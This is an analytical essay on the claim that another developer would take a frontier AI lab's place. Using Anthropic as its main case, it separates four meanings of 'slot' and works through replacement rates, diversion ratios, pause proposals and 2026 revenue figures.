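# What an AI Lab Replaces: Four Meanings of "Slot" in Counterfactual Arguments

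## The claim that another developer would take a lab's place

A frontier AI developer is a company whose best model is at or close to the most capable in existence. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are both frontier developers. The number of others depends on how close a model has to be, and there is no agreed cut-off. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, holds that these two American companies dominate progress and that the others will struggle to catch up. A looser standard also includes Google DeepMind and Elon Musk's xAI. Anyone who uses "frontier" in an argument therefore has to say how close they mean.

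Membership of this group is expensive. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) lists more training data, more computation and better algorithms as the three ingredients that improve models, and more computation means buying or renting enormous numbers of chips. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus the company filed in October 2026 before selling shares to the public, puts its commitments to pay for computing at roughly $800 billion. Few organisations can commit that much, so people easily come to talk about the frontier as if it had a limited number of seats.

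Some of the people who build these models also believe that the technology could end in disaster. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) quotes a warning in the same prospectus that sufficiently advanced AI "could pose catastrophic or existential risks to society". The usual justification for building it anyway includes the claim that if the lab did not exist, another developer would take its place.

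### Why people who fear the technology build it

Seven former OpenAI employees, led by the siblings Dario and Daniela Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), several former employees said the group left mainly because it thought OpenAI's leaders took safety too lightly and did not trust them with such a powerful technology. Some said personal conflict between Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also played a part. Most of the early staff came from the AI safety community, the researchers and policy specialists who work on preventing AI from causing a catastrophe.

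Two years later Anthropic publicly explained its reasoning and described two dangers. The first is the technical alignment problem, in which people may fail to give an AI system the goals they intend and may be unable to notice the failure once the system is more competent than they are, much as a chess novice cannot spot a grandmaster's bad moves. The second is that rapid progress could disrupt employment, economies and the balance of power between states, and could lead companies or nations to race each other and release untrustworthy systems.

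Anthropic concluded that "it's necessary to do safety research on 'frontier' AI systems", and gave several reasons. The most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers need to know how a method's performance changes as models grow. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models is likely to produce evidence strong enough to convince others.

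This is an argument from access. A safety researcher needs a frontier model to study, and the argument holds whether or not another company would have built a similar one. Anthropic did worry that safety research might speed up the release of dangerous technology, and it had already acted on that worry. It trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, kept it for safety research, and began to release it only when the gap between Claude and the best publicly available models had narrowed. Holding Claude back made sense only if an early release would have added something that no other company was yet supplying. On the company's reasoning, a release would add less once the gap had narrowed.

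Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the values and behaviour the company wants its models to have, makes the claim about other developers explicitly. The January 2026 edition opens by explaining why the company exists. Anthropic calls its position a calculated bet and says that "if powerful AI is coming regardless", labs that put safety first should be among the leaders and not "cede that ground" to developers who care less about it. The passage cites the 2023 essay for support, but the main text of that essay argues from access and does not claim that a rival would otherwise have taken Anthropic's place.

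Written out in steps, the bet runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI will arrive whether or not this lab helps to build it.
2. If the lab stays out, developers who care less about safety will hold the ground that it would have held.
3. The world is safer with a careful developer on that ground than with a careless one.
4. A careful developer should therefore build.

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has given two further versions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that declining to build the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or lets authoritarian powers control it. Here the careless developer of step 2 is a state or a company it controls. A reader who doubts that another Californian start-up would have taken Anthropic's place might still worry that such a developer would.

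The second version depends much less on step 2. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls the idea that led to Anthropic's founding, which was that a careful lab could make the overall risk from AI lower than "what it would be if we didn't exist". The lab would do this through what he calls a race to the top, in which rivals copy good practices because they would otherwise lose staff, customers or reputation. For example, when a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. Amodei has an interest in making this claim, but the mechanism is plausible. If it works, a lab can reduce the total risk even without taking another developer's place, provided that its example improves other developers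 by more than its competition speeds them up. Amodei acknowledges that competition has this effect. He writes that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field".

### The objection that a new lab adds a competitor

The simplest reply to the founding argument is that a new lab replaces nobody. OpenAI carried on after the seven left, so the field had one more developer than before. On this view, the new lab attracts more money to the field, trains more people to build large models and gives every rival a reason to release sooner. Some critics within the safety community go further, arguing that a safety-first company that competes on capability speeds up the arrival of dangerous AI by more than its safety work could make up for.

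In *Anthropic*, a set of notes on the company's 2023 essay, Matuschak says the essay does not discuss how the company's actions would affect other labs, or the strong incentives to accelerate that its founders, funders and employees would face. The second criticism is the stronger one. Anthropic did suggest in the essay that other developers might invest more in safety once they saw that safety made models more valuable, and it named acceleration as a danger. But it did not work out how rivals would respond to a new competitor or explain why its own people would resist market pressure, and the objection depends on both.

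Other critics reject step 1. Karpf (2026) writes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that "nothing about the AI future is inevitable," because regulation shapes what companies find profitable, and so what they build. Amodei considers a pause in AI development both infeasible and undesirable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees. He would have the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If the talks failed and China's leadership was determined to race, he would resume development, as slowly as possible without losing. He accepts that a rival might take the place of developers that pause, but disputes that anyone has yet tried hard enough to prevent it.

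Some also doubt step 3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. If a developer's care makes little difference to the outcome, it matters little which developer holds the lab's place.

The claim about replacement also bears on decisions a lab makes long after its founding. Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will accept embedded evaluators (outside inspectors with much the same access as employees) whatever its rivals do, but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does the same. A company has reason to wait for the others if it expects them to take its place when it slows down, but if they are racing mainly because it is, it has reason to slow down without waiting.

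### Counterfactuals and the replacement rate

Defenders and critics both compare the actual world with a counterfactual, which is the world as it would have been, or would become, if someone made a stated change, such as never founding the lab. Nobody can observe a counterfactual, so people have to estimate it.

Suppose that a town has one bakery, which sells 1,000 loaves a week. A second bakery opens, and a year later it sells 400 loaves a week while the first sells 700, for a total of 1,100. The second bakery's effect is the difference between the town's sales today and what they would be today if it had never opened. That can differ from the change since last year, because if a housing estate had been built in the meantime, the first bakery might now be selling 1,050 loaves a week on its own. This example assumes that no estate was built and that the first bakery would still be selling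 1,000.

Of the newcomer's 400 loaves, then, the older shop would have sold 300, and nobody would have sold the other 100. The replacement rate is the fraction of what the newcomer supplies that others would supply in its absence:

replacement rate = (others' supply without the newcomer − others' supply with it) ÷ newcomer's supply = (1,000 − 700) ÷ 400 = 0.75

At a rate of 0, everything the newcomer sells adds to the total. At a rate of 1, the town buys as much bread as it would have bought anyway, and the newcomer changes only who bakes it. That may still be worth a good deal if the new baker is cleaner than the old one. The founding argument for a safety-focused lab is similar. It is strongest when the rate is close to 1, because the lab then adds almost no dangerous development to the total and shifts some of it to a more careful developer. Critics who say that a new lab only adds a competitor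 are saying that the rate is close to 0.

The figure also leaves out the possibility that a newcomer increases what others supply. In the bakery example, the older baker might be so alarmed by the competition that she bakes more than she ever did before. A fraction between 0 and 1 can't represent that effect, so it has to be counted separately. Critics mean this effect when they say that one lab's racing makes others race.

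The effect of removing the second bakery also depends on whether it closes after ten years or never opens at all. If it closes after ten years, the older baker may already have sold her spare oven, and customers may go short for months while she buys another. Likewise, a lab's replacement rate can be different if it leaves than if it had never been founded.

Finally, the replacement rate depends on what one counts. If nobody else would have opened a second bakery, the same town has a replacement rate of 0.75 for loaves and 0 for shops.

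### Four things a lab might be said to replace

Call whatever a lab occupies, and another developer would fill in its absence, a slot. The word has no fixed meaning until the speaker names a quantity, and in arguments about AI labs it can stand for at least four:

- a share of revenue, meaning that customers would spend with other developers the money they now spend with the lab;
- a leading position, meaning that another company would join the few developers whose models are the most capable;
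- staff, capital and chips, meaning that other developers would hire the people, raise the money and buy the hardware that the lab now uses;
- the chance of building the first dangerous system, meaning that someone else would be first to build an AI able to cause a catastrophe if it pursues the wrong goals or falls into the wrong hands.

Some of these are shares or ranks, which somebody always holds, while others are amounts that can grow or shrink.

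Anthropic at the end of 2026 illustrates each meaning. Its revenue for the first half of the year was $16.3 billion, up from $1.2 billion in the same months of 2025, the Los Angeles Times reports. Alberto counts it as one of two companies in the lead. It has about 5,300 employees, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), and it raised $81.3 billion in its public share sale and another $26 billion privately. On the first dangerous system, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows think Anthropic "is the most likely company to get everyone killed". He was reporting opinion, without measurements to support it, about who would cause the catastrophe, which is a separate question from sales.

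Anthropic says in the web edition of *Claude's Constitution* that commercial success pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms. If so, revenue helps sustain a leading position. The claim that a rival that took over the revenue would also gain the position needs a separate argument.

Two people can accept all these facts and still disagree about whether another developer would take Anthropic's place. One thinks so because Anthropic's customers would buy from OpenAI or Google instead. The other disagrees because she thinks no third company is ready to build models as good as the two leaders'. Both may be right, since OpenAI could take on all of Anthropic's customers and the field would still have one fewer leading developer.

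## Stating the claim so that it can be tested

Nobody can check whether "someone else would take its place" is true until the speaker has said what would happen, when, and to what. A reader who meets the claim can rewrite it as a sentence with five blanks:

> If the lab [change] in [date], then [supplier] would supply [quantity] by [deadline].

The change is whatever the speaker imagines happening to the lab. Perhaps nobody ever founded it, or it closes, pauses or sells itself to a rival. The quantity needs a unit and, if the speaker does not mean all of it, a fraction. Here are two invented examples:

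- If Anthropic closed in January 2027, OpenAI and Google would supply 90% of the dollar value of what it now sells by January 2028.
- If nobody had founded Anthropic in 2021, another new company would have supplied a model within six months of the best in existence by the end of 2026.

Either sentence could be true and the other false. An investigator would test the one about closure by looking at how easily customers switch. Testing the one about the founding would mean studying who else was able to start such a company in 2021, which has little to do with customers.

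### How each blank changes the claim

If Anthropic's seven founders had not started it in 2021, they might have stayed at OpenAI or joined another company, and Anthropic's models, methods and customer base would never have existed. By 2026 all of these exist and can move to other companies. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported in June 2026 that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. If it closed, rivals could hire its staff within weeks and offer its customers a similar product. If Anthropic had never existed, rivals would have had to train those people and win those customers from scratch.

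Closing Anthropic also would not undo the effects of founding it. If competition from Anthropic made OpenAI move faster, or Anthropic's example made OpenAI more careful, those effects could continue after Anthropic closed. A person can therefore consistently believe that founding Anthropic was a mistake and that closing it now would also be a mistake.

"Closes" can mean several things. *A frontier AI company should shut down*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that a company close and announce that it does not know how to make its technology safe. The post disputes the refrain that "someone else will just build it instead", arguing that such an announcement might push governments to act and encourage other companies to slow down. A lab that went bankrupt would release the same staff and chips but would give no such warning. A comment on the LessWrong copy of the post suggests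 a milder change, in which the company stops training better models but keeps serving the ones it has. Most customers would presumably stay for a while, so rivals would have little revenue to take over at first, though they could start to catch up technically straight away.

In a takeover, the buyer gets the staff, customers and computing contracts together, and the takeover itself determines who the supplier is. A prior agreement can affect who the buyer is. The 2024 *Summary of phase 1 decision* by the UK's Competition and Markets Authority records that Anthropic had to notify Amazon of any potential change of control, so that Amazon could make a counteroffer.

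The date matters for a pause as well. In the comments on *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, another LessWrong post, one reader thinks a pause would be more likely to work later, when researchers at more labs worry about alignment. Another doubts that anyone would feel safer today if Anthropic had stopped six months earlier. Neither offers much evidence, but they are right to treat a pause now and a pause next year as separate proposals.

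People also have different suppliers in mind. Some picture another American company, but Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would let China take the lead in AI. Whether it would depends on the models and chips that Chinese developers have, so evidence that OpenAI could serve Anthropic's customers doesn't support that fear.

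The deadline is the part people most often leave out, and without it the claim can never be shown to be false. If no replacement has appeared after five years, a defender can say one is still coming. *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* considers a fixed period of three months, in which Anthropic stops all capabilities work and puts everything into safety. It judges that Meta, xAI and the Chinese labs are unlikely to catch up much in that time. It also expresses the hope that OpenAI and Google DeepMind would feel pressure to join in, which one commenter considers very unlikely. An investigator could at least compare the guess about catching up with how many months behind those labs are. The same guess about a three-year pause would need far stronger evidence.

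Published policies leave blanks too. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others carried on without strong ones, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The warning specifies a change and a supplier. On the date, Anthropic says only that the situation has not yet arisen but looks likely enough to prepare for. The quantity is unclear, because "the pace" could mean who is in front or how fast everyone is moving, and the policy gives no deadline.

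An appendix to the policy comes closer to one. It concerns models that could replace Anthropic's own researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. If Anthropic has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has "a significant lead". Anthropic puts no number on "soon" or "significant", and says that it will often have to rely on its best judgement. This vagueness is understandable in a plan for events nobody has seen, but outsiders can't tell in advance how quickly a rival would have to be catching up for the promise to end.

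### The argument over Amazon's investment

People can argue for some time before noticing that they have filled in the blanks differently. On 25 September 2023, Amazon announced that it would invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, which had already received $300 million from Google (Confino, 2023, *What is Anthropic?*). Effective Altruism Forum users discussed the news under the heading *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic*.

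One commenter took it as further evidence that creating Anthropic had been bad for the world. Another disagreed and asked what would have happened without Anthropic. This second commenter thought Amazon would have put its billions into an AI company with no interest in alignment, so Anthropic was in effect taxing money that would have gone into AI anyway and spending the tax on alignment. The commenter's very rough guess was that the tax was 50%.

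The next person to reply imagined the same world but drew the opposite conclusion. Without Anthropic, they argued, there would probably have been no outside company remotely competitive with OpenAI for Amazon to back, because Anthropic's founders had been responsible for much of OpenAI's earlier success with its GPT models. Someone then asked why a new company could not have hired people away from the top labs. Someone else named the start-ups xAI and Inflection as alternatives, but added that both had arguably started only because Anthropic's split from OpenAI had intensified the race.

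The answer was that both seemed more likely to have started anyway once ChatGPT came out. The person who wrote it then said they had meant a different change, in which Anthropic existed but had declined to partner with Amazon.

That is a much smaller change, and it comes two years later. If Anthropic had turned Amazon down in 2023, it would still have had its staff, its models and Google's $300 million. xAI and Inflection would still have existed, so the dispute about their origins would not have mattered. The useful questions would have been where Amazon's money would have gone instead and whether Anthropic could have raised as much elsewhere. Another commenter in *Amazon to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic* came close to asking the first question. This person preferred a partnership to Amazon funding a viable competitor, or poaching the talent to create one, and thought the comparison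 depended on how likely Amazon was to succeed.

The commenters also had different quantities in mind. The tax argument is about Amazon's capital, while the reply is about whether a strong competitor to OpenAI would have existed. Amazon could have spent the full $4 billion on a company that never came close to matching OpenAI. The same amount of its money would then have gone into AI, but the field would have had one fewer strong developer.

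More recently, a LessWrong user complained that critics of Anthropic skip the comparison altogether. The user does not accept that the world would have had nothing in Anthropic's place, and asks whether a world with only OpenAI and Google DeepMind at the frontier would have had as much safety testing or as much money for safety research. The user is uncertain whether Anthropic has done good overall, but argues that showing it sped up AI is not enough to prove that it did harm.

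This is a fair demand, but nobody takes Anthropic's place among the leaders in the world the user describes. That leaves two developers instead of three. Like Amodei's "race to the top" argument, this defence rests on what Anthropic added and doesn't assume that another lab would have replaced it. It also has to allow for the possibility that the seven founders would have stayed at OpenAI and made it different from the company that exists now.

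### Relative and absolute quantities

Once someone has named the quantity, the most useful question is whether it is relative or absolute. A relative quantity is a share, a rank or a probability of being first. Its total is fixed by definition, so when one lab leaves, the others' portions grow. An absolute quantity is an amount, a count or a date, such as dollars spent or researchers at work, and its total can change when a lab enters or leaves.

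Suppose that three developers sell all the AI services in the world, and that their yearly revenues are $50 billion, $30 billion and $20 billion. The smallest closes, and its customers all give up on AI. The other two sell exactly what they sold before, but their shares of the market rise:

- the largest developer's share goes from 50% to 50 ÷ 80 = 62.5%;
- the middle developer's share goes from 30% to 30 ÷ 80 = 37.5%.

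The remaining labs' shares add up to 100%, so the departed lab's 20% has been refilled. But total spending has fallen by $20 billion, and the replacement rate in dollars is 0. If all the departed lab's customers had switched to rivals instead, the rate in dollars would be 1, and the shares would still add up to 100%. The claim that others would take over the lab's market share is therefore true whether rivals replace all of the lost spending or none of it.

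Ranks work the same way. If one of the top three developers closes, the fourth becomes third without improving its model. The chances of being first to build a dangerous system also work this way, provided that someone eventually builds one. The remaining labs' chances add up to 100% whether one lab's departure delays that system by ten years or not at all.

Each of the four things that a lab might occupy has a relative and an absolute version:

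| What the lab occupies | Relative version, which others refill by arithmetic | Absolute version, which needs evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | The lab's share of all spending on AI services | Dollars that customers spend on AI services in a year |
| A leading position | A place among the top three developers | The number of developers whose best model is within, say, six months of the best in existence |
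| Staff, capital and chips | The lab's share of the researchers, investment and chips in frontier AI | The number of researchers at work, dollars invested and chips in use |
| The first dangerous system | The chance that this lab is the first to build one | The date when anyone first builds one, and the total risk of catastrophe |

Relative quantities such as market share still matter to someone who cares which developer holds them. Because shares add up to 100%, other developers must pick up a lab's share if it is gone, but this doesn't determine whether careful or careless ones would get most of it. A defender who claims that the careless ones would is making an empirical claim and needs evidence for it.

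The two kinds of quantity are easy to confuse. In June 2026 Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, about AI systems that help to develop their own successors. Dawn quotes it as warning that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would accomplish much less than a coordinated one. That is a claim about rank, and a pause doesn't guarantee even a change of rank, because the lab keeps its existing model and loses the lead only if a rival overtakes it. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* paraphrases the warning as "shifting the frontier rather than slowing it". The words "rather than slowing it" add a claim about speed, which a change of leader does not establish. If the new leader reaches each level of capability six months later than the old one would have, the frontier has slowed too. Lawfare, an American publication on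 law and national security, cites the same warning after stating that a single lab's pause "would accomplish little". That may be true, but it needs evidence about how much time the pause would gain.

Marginal risk is the difference between the total risk with a developer and the total risk without it, so it is an absolute quantity, though it can sound like a share. In its scaling policy, Anthropic promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add relatively little to the total. If it relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead while the industry's overall risk is high, it must publish a comparison with its competitors and describe what it has done to encourage regulation. If the argument plays a major part in the decision, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must all approve the risk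 report.

These checks are useful, but the policy's definition of marginal risk analysis assumes part of the answer by referring to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". If rivals are moving faster because Anthropic competes with them, some of the risk from their systems is avoidable and counts as risk that Anthropic adds.

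## Testing whether rivals would take the revenue

When a new company starts selling, some of its customers would otherwise have bought from an existing company, and others would not have bought at all. Economists call the loss of sales by existing companies to the new one "business stealing." In the bakery example, the newcomer took 300 of its 400 weekly loaf sales from the older shop and added 100 to the town's total.

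An AI developer's sales divide in the same way. Suppose that customers spend $100 billion a year on AI services, of which a recent entrant earns $20 billion. Rivals would have earned $14 billion of that if the entrant did not exist, and the other $6 billion is new spending. If the entrant leaves and its customers do what they would have done without it:

- rivals' revenue rises from $80 billion to $94 billion;
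- total spending falls from $100 billion to $94 billion;
- the replacement rate is 14 ÷ 20 = 70%.

As with the bakery, the rate may differ if the entrant closes after years of trading. Some of the customers who provide the $6 billion may have reorganised their work around AI since they first bought it. If so, they would now pay a rival rather than go without it, which would push the rate above 70%.

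### Business stealing and excess entry

The best-known result on business stealing comes from Mankiw and Whinston's *Free entry and social inefficiency* (1986), which asks whether a market that anyone can enter ends up with the right number of firms. The paper finds that such a market tends to end up with too many if each firm must pay a fixed cost to set up, all firms sell the same product at a price above the cost of producing one more unit, and each new firm causes the existing ones to sell less.

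An entrant counts all of its profit as a gain and ignores what its rivals lose. Suppose every firm in the $100 billion market keeps 25 cents of each dollar of sales as profit, before set-up costs. The entrant makes $5 billion on its $20 billion of sales. If its set-up costs are $3 billion a year, it still makes $2 billion, so it will enter. But its rivals lose $14 billion of sales, which reduces their profit by $3.5 billion and leaves the firms as a group $1.5 billion worse off. Unless customers gain at least that much from lower prices, society would be better off without the entrant.

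The result weakens when products differ, because customers then gain from more choice. A study of radio stations in 135 American cities, *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, notes that lower prices or greater variety can offset the loss from business stealing. The result can even reverse, with too few firms entering. Amir, De Castro and Koutsougeras (2014) show in *Free entry versus socially optimal entry* that this happens when each newcomer leads the existing firms to produce more.

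AI developers do face enormous set-up costs, but their products are not identical, and it is unclear whether a new lab makes its rivals sell less or more. The theory also counts only profits and benefits to customers and leaves out any risk of catastrophe, so it can't settle whether founding a safety-focused lab was a good idea. An economist would take a high rate of business stealing as a sign that the entrant wasted its set-up costs, while for someone defending a lab with the founding argument, the same rate supports their case.

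### The diversion ratio

Competition authorities care where a company's customers would go because it affects what a merger would do to prices. If two companies merge and many customers of one regard the other as their second choice, the merged company can raise prices and keep the customers who switch. In *Mergers with Differentiated Products*, Shapiro proposed measuring this switching with what he called the diversion ratio. The US Justice Department defines it as the fraction of one product's lost sales that goes to a second product after a price rise or other change in the first product's terms.

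Suppose that in the $100 billion market, $9 billion of the departing lab's $20 billion in revenue goes to one rival and $5 billion to another. The diversion ratios are 45% and 25%, which add up to a replacement rate of 70%. The claim that "OpenAI would take the customers" is about a single diversion ratio, while the claim that "someone would" is about the replacement rate.

The diversion ratio depends on the unit used to measure it. *The Diversion Story* (ten Kate and Niels, 2014) points out that people have used the term both for the fraction of departing customers who switch to a rival and for the rival's extra sales as a fraction of the sales lost. These differ if customers buy less after they switch. The ratio in revenue also differs from the ratio in units if the products have different prices. In an example from Oxera (2018), an economics consultancy, one product loses 100 units of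 sales and another gains 30, so the diversion ratio in units is 30%. But the first product costs €3 and the second €2, so the ratio in revenue is (30 × 2) ÷ (100 × 3) = 20%.

The same confusion can arise with AI services. The investor Vinod Khosla, an early backer of OpenAI, says in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Is Public* that OpenAI charges less than Anthropic for tokens, the chunks of text that developers bill by. If he is right, a customer that moved all its work from Anthropic to OpenAI could use as much AI as before and spend less. Khosla has a stake in OpenAI's success, but readers can check his claim against the companies' list prices.

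The quickest way to estimate diversion is to assume that customers would move to the remaining firms in proportion to those firms' market shares. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic lays the groundwork for $300Bn IPO* (2025) puts shares of business use of AI models at 32% for Anthropic, 25% for OpenAI and 20% for Google, which leaves 23% for everyone else. It doesn't say where the figures come from. If Anthropic closed, OpenAI would get 37% of Anthropic's business use (25 ÷ 68), Google 29% and the others 34%.

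These add up to 100% only because the method assumes that every customer stays in the market, so the total is not evidence that they would stay. Collins, a law professor at Georgetown University, teaches a version that first sets aside the fraction of customers who leave the market, 15% in one of his examples. With that fraction, OpenAI's portion falls to 31%. The fraction still has to be estimated separately. In *The Use of Proportional Market Shares as Estimates of Diversion Ratios*, Vassallo used a model of demand to show that the estimates are far too high if they ignore customers who leave, and can be too high or too low even if they account for them.

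An estimate from a merger case also may not fit a lab's closure. After a small price rise, the customers who leave are the ones who cared least about staying. A closure forces everyone out, including customers whose work depends on something only this lab does well.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

Anthropic's finances became public in autumn 2026. Its October prospectus was part of the registration statement that the US Securities and Exchange Commission requires before a public share sale. *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added third-quarter results, and Anthropic (2026) announced that the commission had declared the statement effective on 18 November. OpenAI submitted a draft registration statement confidentially in June, according to Engadget's *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*, and has not published its accounts. Outsiders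 know about its sales mostly from people who have seen its investor presentations.

| Figure | Amount | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, revenue in 2024 | $386 million | Company filing, annual accounts |
| Anthropic, revenue in 2025 | $4.585 billion | Company filing, annual accounts |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.286 billion | Company filing, part-year accounts |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | Company filing, part-year accounts |
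| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | $5.7 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI, second quarter of 2026 | $6.7 billion | Press report |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | Unnamed person familiar with the matter |

Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* and *Anthropic revised S-1* give the Anthropic figures. US rules require audited annual accounts in a registration statement but allow unaudited accounts for part of a year, so the 2024 and 2025 figures should be audited and the 2026 figures probably are not. Asianet Newsable takes OpenAI's quarterly figures from The Information, a technology news site. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* separately reports the third-quarter figure, citing an anonymous source. OpenAI declined to comment.

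Some larger published figures are run rates, or annualised revenue, which scale sales over a short recent period up to a year. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, reports a run rate of $81 billion from Anthropic's filing, while four times the company's third-quarter revenue would be $68 billion. OpenAI's run rate was about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged in two months, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026). Blake (2026), in *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*, gives an earlier figure of about $70 billion and attributes part of the reduction to different accounting. An argument about replacement should use revenue over a stated period where possible.

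Even the quarterly figures aren't fully comparable. When a customer buys Claude through Amazon, Microsoft or Google, Anthropic counts the whole bill as revenue and records the cloud company's cut as a cost, as Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains. If a rival counted only what it kept from such a sale, a customer who switched to it and paid the same bill would appear to have cut its spending.

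### Why growth at both companies does not reveal the ratio

Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Anthropic's revenue grew by about 47% and OpenAI's by nearly 50%. This does not show whether the two companies are taking customers from each other, because there are no figures for what either would have earned without the other.

If rivals would have earned an extra $15.3 billion in the third quarter had Anthropic not existed, the replacement rate is 90%, since Anthropic earned $17 billion. If they would have earned only an extra $1.7 billion, the rate is 10%. The actual revenues are the same in both cases, $10 billion for OpenAI and $17 billion for Anthropic. Demand for AI was growing so fast that OpenAI could have lost a great deal of business to Anthropic and still grown by half.

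Changes in who is growing faster are a little more informative. Anthropic's growth slowed sharply from more than 140% in the second quarter, just as OpenAI's sped up. Mowshowitz attributes this mainly to the models, saying that customers disliked several of Anthropic's releases while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was impressive. The Straits Times also mentions OpenAI's aggressive price cuts. Customers moving from Anthropic to OpenAI would produce this pattern, but so would new customers choosing OpenAI. A price cut can also attract people who would otherwise have bought from nobody.

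Anthropic's prospectus reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much with Anthropic as they had a year earlier. Anthropic therefore did not grow only by signing up other companies' customers. The figure does not show whether the extra money came from budgets for OpenAI, from budgets for other software or staff, or from no existing budget at all.

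### Events that force customers to switch

Better evidence comes from cases where customers lose a supplier for reasons unrelated to its prices or the quality of its models, because the investigator can then see where those customers go.

The closest case so far began with a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War over the company's terms of service. Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports that President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately. In August 2026 a federal court ruled that the department had acted unlawfully when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. For the agencies, the order resembled Anthropic shutting down, because it removed all the company's products at once, whether or not the agencies wanted to keep them. Trump's post named no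 replacement, but later contracts could show which suppliers took over the work, how long the switch took and how much of the work nobody took over.

Those contracts would give a diversion ratio for federal agencies, which may be unusual customers. An agency must keep doing its work and can buy only from approved suppliers, while a start-up that loses its supplier might drop the project. Anthropic also kept serving everyone else, so its rivals did not need the computing capacity to serve all of its customers at once. Some agencies may have delayed switching, hoping the order would not last.

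The suspension of a single model, such as Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, is harder to interpret. Customers who lose one model may switch to another from the same lab, in which case its rivals gain nothing. Customers who expect the model back soon also have little reason to rebuild their software around a competitor's model. Quarterly revenue is too coarse to show any of this, and Anthropic's more than doubled in the quarter that included June. Each customer's daily usage would show who left and who returned, but only the developers and their cloud partners are likely to have those figures.

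The departure of one very large customer would also be evidence of where the revenue goes. Business Today's *Anthropic IPO* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, or roughly $1.1 billion, and that many large clients have no long-term contract. If either of the two left, its new supplier would probably be easy to identify. But a customer that chooses to leave has usually found something it prefers, so its choice is weak evidence of where customers who would rather have stayed would go.

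Some of Anthropic's customers would find it hard to move. PitchBook's *Anthropic: The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an analyst's note, argues that Anthropic's coding tool has become so embedded in how customers test and release software that they would not switch even if a rival had a better model. In ordinary competition, that would protect Anthropic's sales. If Anthropic closed, these customers would have to switch, but rivals might take longer to replace the lost revenue.

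An investigator who can't wait for a closure can ask customers what they would do. Competition authorities already do this, and Oxera describes a merger case in which more than 40,000 people were surveyed. *The Role of Diversion Ratios and Surveys in Horizontal Mergers* explains that economists can combine survey answers with sales data to estimate diversion. A much smaller survey would be useful for Anthropic, because about 250 customers each paid it at least $10 million in the year to September 2026. The answers would need weighting by spending, and people do not always do what they say they will. The survey should also let customers choose options other than switching to a rival. Anthropic warns in its prospectus, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, that customers might cut their spending, switch to cheaper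 models or adopt open-source ones. A company that runs an open-source model on its own computers may use as much AI as before without paying any developer for it.

### From revenue to research

Even if an investigator does all this and finds a replacement rate of 90%, it would not follow that rivals would become more capable or more dangerous. When a law firm moves from Claude to ChatGPT, OpenAI gains a customer, but the switch itself doesn't change OpenAI's model.

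An argument that moves from customers to capability needs a premise linking the two, usually that revenue pays for research and research produces better models. According to The Tribune's report on Anthropic's prospectus, the company's strategy includes reinvesting revenue in research, talent and computing. Its accounts also support the premise. In 2025 Anthropic's revenue covered little more than a third of its operating costs. In the first nine months of 2026 it covered nearly all of them, including research, with revenue of $33.2 billion against operating costs of $34.5 billion, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre*.

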